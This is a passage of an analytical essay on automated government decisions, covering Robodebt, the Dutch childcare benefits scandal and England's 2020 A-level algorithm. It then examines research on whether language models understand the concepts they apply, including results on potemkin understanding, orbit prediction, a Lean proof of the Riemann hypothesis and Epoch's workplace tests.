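Much of this is right. An official who decides whom to help also has to guess at treatment effects, and experience from one town may mislead an official who moves to another. But an official's mistakes affect only that official's cases, whereas hundreds of hospitals bought the same sepsis tool. Comparing the tools with human judgement also leaves out other ways to decide. In Wisconsin, the most serious alternative to the risk score is the proposal by Perdomo and colleagues to choose pupils by their school and district, using no other information about individual pupils.

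Wang and colleagues propose other alternatives, including written priority categories and partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Inzlicht finds lotteries absurd for decisions such as parole, and observes that setting a minimum standard already involves some prediction. Wang and colleagues also say that lotteries may not suit decisions such as bail. For scarce places on a training course, a lottery would treat applicants equally and also work as an experiment. The office could estimate the treatment effect by comparing applicants who got a place with those who didn't.

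Some predictive systems have measured benefits. Liu and colleagues mention one sepsis system that led to more treatment and another that was followed by a fall in deaths. The second result comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of it. The evidence from Georgia State is stronger because it comes from a randomised trial, but the trial tested a package that included human advisers. These results suggest that prediction can help, but they are compatible with a presumption against using such systems that a developer can overcome with evidence.

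Inzlicht agrees that agencies should test whether a system improves on what they do now, so the two sides disagree mostly about what should happen before the results are in. The answer probably depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a score only determines which jobseekers get an extra interview, an employment service could introduce it in some randomly chosen offices and compare them with the rest, at little risk to anyone. If a score helps keep people in jail, a mistake means the defendant loses weeks or months of freedom, so it seems reasonable to ask the developer for evidence before using it.

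## Automated rules and the cases they misread

Automated systems can harm many people by applying written rules, even though this looks safer than acting on a prediction because nobody has to guess the future and anyone with the facts can check the result. The Australian government unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people using a fixed-rule system that did little more than divide and subtract. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and England's 2020 exam grades involved statistical models as well as rules, but much of the harm came from people applying rules to cases the rules did not fit.

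### Robodebt

Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, pays people who are out of work, studying or raising children. From 2010 the law made each payment depend on the person's income in that fortnight, so recipients had to report their earnings every two weeks. In July 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, changed how it compared these reports with tax records. The tax records showed only total earnings for a period of employment, often a whole year, not fortnightly earnings.

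*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the ruling that approved the first compensation, describes how the system worked. Software divided a person's total income evenly among the fortnights, a step known as income averaging. If the result differed from what the person had reported, the software sent a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures. Anyone who did not send enough evidence in time got a debt calculated from the averaged income.

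Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and lawfully claims unemployment benefit for the second half. Her employer's tax record covers the whole year, so averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. According to YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017), Newstart, the main unemployment benefit at the time, paid a single person aged 22 or over without children A$538.80 a fortnight. Each dollar of income between A$104 and A$254 reduced this by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 by 60 cents.

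| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$538.80 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$16.20 |

The imaginary A$1,000 reduces her benefit by A$522.60 a fortnight (A$75 plus A$447.60). Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a supposed debt of A$6,793.80, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing. A 10% recovery fee, which the software at first added automatically when people did not respond, would bring the demand to about A$7,473.

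Deanna Amato, who later challenged her debt in court, was in much the same position. She worked full-time for the first six months of the tax year and then claimed a student benefit. Averaging also went wrong when the employer's dates were right but the hours were irregular, and irregular earnings were normal among the people the scheme checked. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by the social policy researcher who analysed government data for the later public inquiry, reports that only about 5% of Newstart recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, as did under 3% of young people on benefits.

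The department had used the same records more safely before. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports that data matching used to find about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious and could require employers to supply the missing details. The department planned 783,000 checks for 2016–17. It could run so many mainly because it stopped asking employers and made recipients find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left six years earlier. The tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for two years, and the department's own website had said six months.

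A mismatch in the records had therefore changed from a guide to whom to investigate into a default that took effect unless the recipient disproved it. This did not require full automation. From July 2015, staff applied the new approach by hand to about 100,000 cases, before the online system opened the following year.

One woman in Glenn's report, Ms H, received a demand for A$5,874.53 because the tax record showed her working for a business all year, though she had left in November. The business had since changed owners several times and she couldn't get payslips, but staff told her that her bank statements were not enough. After more than three months the department reduced the debt to zero. A note still on her file showed that it had confirmed her leaving date with the employer in 2010. Another recipient, a casual security guard, accepted the tax office's yearly total online because it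 was correct. He did not realise that the software would spread it across fortnights when he had not worked, and he got a false debt of A$3,777.43.

By May 2017 tribunals had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 decisions, and the government neither followed nor appealed them. Glenn criticised the letters, the deadlines and the burden on recipients, but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. The arithmetic was correct, but the more important question was whether the department could lawfully treat a missing payslip as evidence of income. In November 2019 the government conceded in Amato's case that it could not.

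The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the inquiry's account of how the scheme was approved. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and in February 2015 officials told ministers that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

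This evidence changed the legal case. In 2021 Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little sign that senior officials had known it was unlawful. Victims could then use the inquiry's documents to allege that some of these officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. The government settled before any court ruled on that allegation.

The government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 people. It agreed to cancel the debts and refund the money, and paid a further A$112 million under the 2021 settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved another settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement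 approved* (2026). Many can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed ones in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected to these debts, and the new settlement lets some bereaved relatives claim for psychiatric illness.

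SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so about A$1 billion of it was probably claimed but never collected. The government has agreed to refund or pay out the rest, about A$1.4 billion, because of a scheme that was part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Record checks found some real overpayments. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action got nothing from the 2021 settlement, largely because the department had worked out their debts from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence. Matching records was a reasonable way to decide whom to ask, but the scheme went wrong when it treated the lack of a satisfactory answer as proof of a debt.

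### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands helps parents pay for childcare by giving them money in advance and checking their claims later. From the 2000s until 2019, the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration demanded large repayments from parents who had made small mistakes or none, and it wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters. A harsh law, harsh officials and an algorithm each did a different kind of damage, although accounts of the scandal often blame the algorithm.

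The algorithm was a statistical model that the office introduced in 2013. It gave claims a risk score, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The score alone did not establish that anyone owed money. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had for a time used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents could face more checks because of their nationality.

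The repayments were so large because of how the office read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid all of their share, they could lose the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000, of which the state pays €8,000, and the parents have proof of paying only €1,800 of their €2,000 share. If the office reduced the benefit in proportion, it would pay 80% of the €9,800 in proven costs and ask for €160 back. Under its all-or-nothing reading, it would ask for the full €8,000. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld that reading for years, until October 2019.

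Officials made things worse. In 2014 they stopped the benefits of several hundred families because they suspected fraud at the childminding agency the families used, a decision that required no risk score. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families and judged it disproportionately harsh. Parents sent in documents without learning what was supposedly missing. Officials also refused ordinary payment plans to parents they had labelled as deliberately or grossly at fault, which made large debts ruinous.

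The parents, their lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament kept raising the matter. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month, and the state has since offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each.

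The office's reading of the law explains most of the financial ruin. Even without the model, a family checked for another reason could have lost €8,000 over a €200 gap. If the office had kept the model but asked for proportionate repayments, a family picked unfairly would have had to find its receipts and pay back perhaps €160. The model was still harmful because it could select foreign parents for checks more often than others, which would have been wrong even if every repayment had been small.

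### England's A-level grades in 2020

A-levels are the exams that most English pupils take at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled the exams. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, expected many of these grades to be generous and wanted the overall results to resemble those of earlier years.

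For most classes, its model set aside the teachers' grades and used only their rankings. For each school, subject and grade, it calculated the share of pupils who should get that grade:

share = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who got the grade in recent years. The other terms adjust for a year group that is stronger or weaker than usual. q is the share of this year's pupils expected to get the grade, based on their earlier exam results and national patterns, and p is the same figure for the school's previous pupils. r is the share of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on file. The model then assigned grades to pupils in rank order.

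A school might have a class of 20 in a subject where 10% of its past pupils got an A and none got an A*, the top grade. If this year's pupils had much the same earlier results as their predecessors, the adjustment q − p is zero and the class gets two As and no A*, however good the best pupil's work is. Her own earlier results count only as one-twentieth of the class's. The same method could fail the lowest-ranked pupil because a past pupil at the school had failed.

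When Ofqual published the results in August, it had lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had given. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the economist Diane Coyle notes that the model penalised the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. The model left out very small classes because they had too few past results, so pupils in those classes largely kept their teachers' grades. Private schools have more small classes, so their pupils often escaped the downgrading.

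Parliament's education committee had warned in July that the method might disadvantage some groups of pupils, but most people saw the problem only when the grades came out. Pupils who had missed their university offers protested in the streets. Within days the government gave everyone the teacher's grade unless the model's was higher. By then universities had filled places using the first results, so they had to find room for many more students.

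The model could look sensible overall. Suppose 100 schools like the one above each have 20 pupils, and three of those 2,000 pupils would have earned an A* in an exam. A model that gives no pupil an A* is right about the top grade for 1,997 of them, or 99.85%. The three it gets wrong are all pupils who would have done far better than their school's record suggested. Coyle argues that such injustice was inevitable because Ofqual could not both hold each school's grades steady and be fair to every individual.

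More data might have identified some of those pupils, but they had another objection that greater accuracy would not answer. A grade is supposed to certify what a pupil has done, not how other people at her school performed. An insurer can reasonably charge a group rate because it only has to be right about the group, but a university that rejects an applicant because of her grade is judging her as an individual. Even if the model had predicted her grade correctly, she would have had no chance to earn a better one.

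### The missing fact

Each of these rules omitted a fact that mattered to the result. Averaging left out when people earned their money, the all-or-nothing reading of Dutch law left out how small a shortfall was, and Ofqual's model left out most of what distinguished a pupil from earlier pupils at the school. These facts resemble the broken leg in Meehl's example, but broken legs are rare, while unstable earnings were so common among Australian benefit recipients that the exceptions far outnumbered the people who fitted the rule.

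A rule in software makes the same mistake in every similar case, so the mistakes do not cancel out. But centralised records can make the damage easier to repair. Once the Australian government admitted the error, it could identify the debts based on income averaging and refund people who had never complained. Nobody could do that for decades of inconsistent decisions by individual officials.

The missing fact would have done less harm if the authorities had looked for it themselves. Instead they left that to the person affected, who was often badly placed to find it. A right to appeal is of limited use to someone who cannot get the evidence. Ms H could not make a business with new owners produce her payslips, although the department had legal powers to demand them. Dutch parents could not supply a document that nobody had named. The English pupils' position was different because the exam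 paper they needed as evidence did not exist.

### The cost of leaving it to officials

Giving officials more discretion could prevent some of these errors, since a person who hears that a job ended in November can see that averaging makes no sense. But discretion also harms people, and those harmed are harder to count. An official can use it to favour a neighbour or to make life difficult for a claimant with a foreign name. In Harris County, as described earlier, a defendant's chance of release depended heavily on which magistrate was on duty. A claimant with a fixed entitlement at least knows what to expect and can get it even if the official dislikes them.

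Human discretion also went wrong in the cases above. Dutch officials used their discretion to refuse payment plans. In Ms H's case, a compliance officer reviewed the file by hand and wrongly decided that she had worked all year. When England went back to teachers' grades, the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Pupils whose teachers had graded strictly then competed for university places with pupils whose teachers had been generous. Going back to teachers' grades helped the three exceptional pupils in the example, but it introduced another kind of unfairness, which was harder to see because no formula recorded it.

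Governments automate many simple rules without much trouble. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described in 2002 how computers had come to handle student grants and speeding fines in the Netherlands with little involvement from front-line officials. They argued that discretion had moved from these officials to the system designers. The designers decide once, for everybody, what counts as income or what happens when a record is missing. This is efficient, but one bad choice can go uncorrected for years.

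Estonia's unemployment benefit software applies fixed rules, as Robodebt did, but its rules come from the statute, and the registers hold the facts needed to apply them. Robodebt applied a test that was not in Australian law to records that lacked the one fact the law required. Australian employers have since begun reporting wages to the tax office every payday, which can remove much of the second problem because software can often look up income that it once had to estimate.

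Better records would not have prevented the first problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that departments publish the rules their automated systems use so outside experts can examine them. Publishing the rules would have helped in Australia, where averaging income plainly conflicted with the fortnightly test. It would have helped less in the Netherlands, because the highest court had approved the all-or-nothing reading of the law, and software that applied this reading flawlessly would have ruined the same families.

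Cases like the Dutch one are the best argument for letting officials use some discretion even where a rule is clear. An agency could limit the risk of abuse by letting them depart from the rule only in the citizen's favour and requiring written reasons that someone else reviews. Some favouritism would remain, because officials would still choose whom to spare. But wrongly forgiving a €200 shortfall costs the public only €200, while an official with no power to forgive it may have to take €8,000 from a family.

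Looking into individual cases also costs money, which is why the Australian department stopped doing it. Its old method left about 280,000 discrepancies a year uninvestigated, and some of the people involved had been overpaid. If an agency can't afford to find out whether someone owes it money, the lawful course may be not to collect it.

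## Do language models understand what they are asked to decide?

The Robodebt software divided a year's income by 26, and nobody supposed that it knew what a job was. People expect more of a language model, because it can discuss a claim, quote the law and give reasons for its answer. Many critics reply that a fluent answer is no sign of understanding, and that officials should therefore not rely on one. Their argument usually goes something like this:

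1. Training teaches a language model to predict text.
2. Predicting text is not understanding.
3. Public decisions require understanding.
4. Therefore officials should not delegate public decisions to language models.

Premise 1 is true but leaves out the later stages of training. Premise 2 is true if it only means that predicting and understanding are different. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that training a system to predict text can't also make it understand. A student who studies only to pass an exam may still learn the subject, because knowing the subject is a good way to pass.

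In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small neural network did clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Early in training, the network memorised the sums it had seen and failed on others. Later it developed a general method, which treats numbers as rotations around a circle, and got new sums right too. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research on the inner workings of language models makes it increasingly hard to maintain that they merely imitate patterns in language. They also point out that models, unlike humans, think using several dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. A sound general method and a crude shortcut could both contribute to the same answer.

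### Four meanings of "understand"

The argument is hard to assess because people use "understand" to mean at least four things. Suppose the law grants unemployment benefit only to people who lost their jobs involuntarily, and a man claims it after resigning because his employer had stopped paying him.

- Applying a concept means telling correctly whether new cases fall under it, such as whether this resignation counts as involuntary.
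- Having a causal model means being able to answer what-if questions, such as whether more people would resign if the office paid claims like his.
- Connecting words to the world means linking "unpaid wages" to money that never reached someone's account, and not just to other words that often appear nearby.
- Having a stake in being right means that a wrong answer matters to whoever gives it.

The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg are mainly concerned with causal models. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), they argue that AI works from past data and is therefore largely backward-looking and imitative, while people can form a theory about causes and act on it before the data support it. For example, around 1900 the record of failed flying machines and the opinion of several eminent scientists counted against powered flight, but the Wright brothers had a theory of what flight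 required. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and experimented on each part. Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633. Its output would presumably have contradicted Galileo's claim that the earth goes round the sun.

In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

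They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages along an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander faces an angry bear with only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't work out a useful answer because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning if its training data also connected language to something outside language.

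Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, thinks that even this would not be enough. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls what AI systems do "reckoning", meaning calculation, however powerful. He reserves "judgment" for "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". On his account, someone with judgment cares whether their picture of a situation is accurate, and will give it up if it isn't. Smith follows the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers don't care about anything.

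Researchers can test whether a language model applies concepts correctly and, to some extent, whether it has a causal model. Its connection to the world is harder to test, and there is no accepted test for whether it has a stake in the decision.

### Defining a concept and using it

Exams work for people because human misunderstandings tend to be consistent. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions reveal the mistake. If a person can define a concept properly, examiners can usually trust them to use it.

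In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also holds for language models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly, asking it to say whether an example fitted the concept, write a new example that met certain conditions, or edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting.

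The models got about 27% of the yes-or-no questions wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. They failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB verse rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

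Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not fail in this way. They support this with examples of the models' mistakes, which are weaker evidence than results from people given the same tasks would be. Some of the questions left room for disagreement, such as whether a post on an internet forum showed a particular psychological bias. But when the researchers showed each model its own examples and asked whether they fitted the concept, its answer contradicted its earlier one about 11% of the time.

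All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. *Frontier Lag* (2026) finds that academic tests of AI generally lag behind the available models, though it warns that old results are not necessarily wrong. Some of the tested models already contradicted themselves far less than others, with GPT-4o doing so on about 32% of its examples and o3-mini, a later OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, on under 2%. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a harder check, in which the models graded answers to questions they had written.

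*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a related weakness in newer models, which were better at judging whether a given answer is acceptable than at listing all the acceptable answers. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus both scored between 0.93 and 0.96 out of 1 at judging, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Opus 0.08 lower. Both had more trouble listing answers when the problems involved computer code. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning for this comparison. Switching it on closed the gap wherever the model could find the answers by working through a rule.

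An employment office could have the same problem if it asked a model to list every circumstance in which a resignation counts as involuntary. The list might look complete but omit unpaid wages, even though the model would have classified that case correctly if someone had described it. Asking the model to explain the law would teach the office little, so it would do better to have the model decide a thousand old claims, including unusual ones, and compare the results with decisions that experienced officials had checked.

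### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between the sun and each planet. The force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also covers things Kepler's ellipses don't, such as a falling apple.

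Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions to predict what came next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

They then trained the same network a little further to predict the force on each planet. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points and had it predict the rest. This should have been easy for a network that had based its orbit predictions on something like gravity, but the force predictions were poor. The researchers repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. They found a different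 formula in each of five samples of solar systems. All five formulas were wrong, and three did not include distance. A very simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

The team found a similar pattern with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. But when the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places while still getting the set of legal next moves right. The network had apparently kept only the information about the board that it needed to predict the next move.

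A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), shows that this failure depended partly on how the network was set up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added random noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

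| Past positions available | How well the network's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse (R²) | How well it encoded the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Given 100 past positions of a planet, the network worked rather like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to them and continuing the curve. Two positions were too few to do this well, and when the network had only two, its internal activity contained an almost exact record of the force on the planet. Two are enough for Newton's method because his law determines a planet's next position from its current position and the one before.

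The network with the long history forecast better, so an agency choosing by forecasts would have picked the less Newtonian one. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues suspect that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they did not establish this. They also had to know about force beforehand to look for it. Finding the force in a network's internal activity doesn't prove that the network would use it for a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

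Governments face the same difficulty when they change a policy. A model that has forecast unemployment well by continuing existing patterns may still be unable to predict what happens if the government halves how long it pays benefits.

These networks were trained only on orbits, whereas language models are trained on text that includes physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and ten numbers, and asked them to supply the remaining numbers, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models could surely have stated Newton's law. The test was small, with five solar systems per model, and a physicist might also have needed time to work out what the unlabelled numbers were.

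Later results are mixed. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), models had to propose the approach behind a scientific advance. Graders scored the proposals' feasibility between 4.8 and 6.0 out of 10, depending on the model. GPT-5.4's proposals came closest to the approach that had worked, but scored only 3.3 for similarity to it. The low score may overstate the weakness, since several approaches can work and the proposals were compared only with the one that somebody tried.

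Much stronger evidence on the other side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does and how to win, which is a basic form of causal learning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 99.9%. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can only imitate its past data. But a player can see the effect of an action within seconds, whereas a ministry that changes the benefit rules may wait years for results and can't start again.

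### The Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive evidence that language models can go beyond their training data comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

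The people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the logic. A shorter version of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November and also passed its checks.

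Producing the proof was a very demanding test of understanding in the first sense, applying concepts to new cases. The model had to use each mathematical concept correctly at every step, and it could not have copied the argument, because no existing text contained a proof.

Lean's automatic checking surely helped, since it lets a model make many mistakes and keep only the steps that pass. But there are far too many possible proofs of that length for trial and error to find a correct one unless most of the attempts are already sensible. Alpöge contributed too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, published in November 2026, quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So a good deal of the mathematics came from the model, though it did not choose the problem and solve it alone.

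If a language model could prove the Riemann hypothesis by predicting text, critics' objection that it only predicts text would no longer help an official judge what such a system can't do.

People could also be sure that the theorem was true before they could follow the proof. Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide for human readers, with the help of several AI systems. The draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements, none of which it proves outright. Mathematicians can wait a while to understand the proof, because Lean settles whether it is correct. But a person who has lost a benefit would usually want reasons that they or their lawyer can follow, and no program can certify that the office interpreted "involuntary" properly.

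### Work without a proof checker

Most office work is more like interpreting that word than like writing a proof in Lean. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested how much of its own work AI could do. In the first round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standard it expects of its employees.

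Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones that called for judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

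That was a causal mistake, because the limit, not a lack of ability in the models, caused the missing answers. The same kind of mistake could mislead a minister. Suppose a benefits office finds that 22% of claimants did not complete a new online form, which timed out after five minutes. An adviser who reports that a fifth of claimants are unwilling to cooperate has calculated the proportion correctly but misidentified the cause.

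Epoch published a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own report may not help much.

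These results come from one small organisation, which set the standard and did the grading. A model that meets 82% of the requirements could still save an employee a lot of time, and Epoch has already handed over one task, making basic charts, because a model now usually gets it right first time. The shortfall may not last long, since a score of 82% in November would have been well ahead of the leaders in October. For now, though, models can't be relied on to notice which result in a report matters most, even though models of the same generation can help to prove a famous theorem.

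The gap between the two results is partly explained by how easily each kind of work can be checked. Lean rejects every faulty step, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds, and developers can also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. There is no automatic check for whether a report captures the main point. There is also none for much of the advice that governments need, or for the political choices that, according to some theorists, have no correct answer.

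### Which public decisions require understanding

Premise 3 can't be true of every public decision. Estonia's benefit software lawfully decides claims by applying a rule that people understood when they wrote it, though the software itself understands nothing in any of the four senses.

The premise is much more plausible when the law uses a word such as "involuntary" and somebody must apply it to cases its drafters did not foresee. An official or system that can't do this correctly should not decide such claims. But here premise 2 fails as a general claim, because models that began by learning to predict text can now apply very difficult concepts to new cases, though still unevenly, as the Epoch results show. An office can test whether a particular model is good enough for a particular kind of claim, and the answer may change with the next model.

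Deciding whom to help, or predicting what a policy will achieve, requires knowledge of causes. Premise 2 is still a useful warning here, because the orbit experiments show that a system can predict almost perfectly without usable knowledge of what produces the pattern, though they don't show that training on prediction always has this result. The causal knowledge doesn't have to come from the model. An office can test a theory with a randomised trial, as the American universities did with their extra advisers, and it should want the same kind of evidence whether the theory comes from a model or an official.

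Bender and Koller's argument about words and the world applies most directly to a system that has learned from text alone. Developers now also train models on images and on the results of running programs, and Bender and Koller's own account allows that such training can contribute something to understanding. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds little here, because nobody can see or touch prime numbers. In a public office, even a good grasp of what "unpaid wages" means would not reveal whether this particular man's wages arrived. An official who decides from the file is in the same position. Somebody has to check the file against the facts, for instance by asking the employer or looking at a bank statement, which nobody did in Ms H's case.

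None of these tests shows whether a model has a stake in being right, since a proof can be correct even if it doesn't matter to whoever produced it. Neither the training nor the results give much reason to think that a model cares about the man who resigned, so premise 2 still stands under this meaning. The dispute is about premise 3, and whether anyone deciding his claim has to care.

Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, warns against comparing AI with an idealised picture of human judgement. She is replying to Dariusz Jemielniak, who argues that AI weakens an organisation's ability to question its own assumptions. She accepts that current systems often can't tell when someone has framed a problem wrongly, but points out that organisations run by people have the same trouble. One of her examples is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when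 routine and institutional culture kept people from recognising that something was going wrong, even though everyone involved had every reason to care about the result.

Where accuracy is the aim, her point weakens the case for insisting on human judgment, although it doesn't show that a model would have done better. If an office wants a decision-maker with a stake because people who care make fewer mistakes, it can compare error rates, and a model that makes fewer mistakes would meet that need without caring about anything. But Smith's idea of judgment includes responsible action as well as accuracy. The man who resigned may think he is owed a decision by someone who could be ashamed of getting it wrong and would have to face him if they did, and a lower error rate would not give him that.

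## Political choices without an agreed goal

An official who decides whether a resignation was involuntary applies a law, but a parliament that decides whether people who resign should get benefits at all is writing the law, and its members may want different things from it. The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, argues that AI is unfit for choices like the parliament's and that technical progress will not change this.

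### Innerarity's argument

His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The properly political part of government consists of decisions that stay open after experts and data have done all they can.
2. In these decisions people often disagree about what the problem is, can't foresee the results, and could reasonably choose otherwise.
3. Algorithms need a problem that someone has already defined, in terms a computer can calculate with.
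4. So algorithms can't make these decisions well, however much data or computing power they have.

Innerarity argues that political decisions involve ambiguity, uncertainty and contingency. Suppose young people are leaving a declining town. One councillor blames poor training, another blames low pay, and a third thinks the young are right to leave and the town should plan to be smaller. Each would collect different figures. Nobody knows whether a new college would keep young people there, and the council could decide against building one whatever the evidence showed. An algorithm could rank possible sites for the college, but only after someone had decided that the town needed one.

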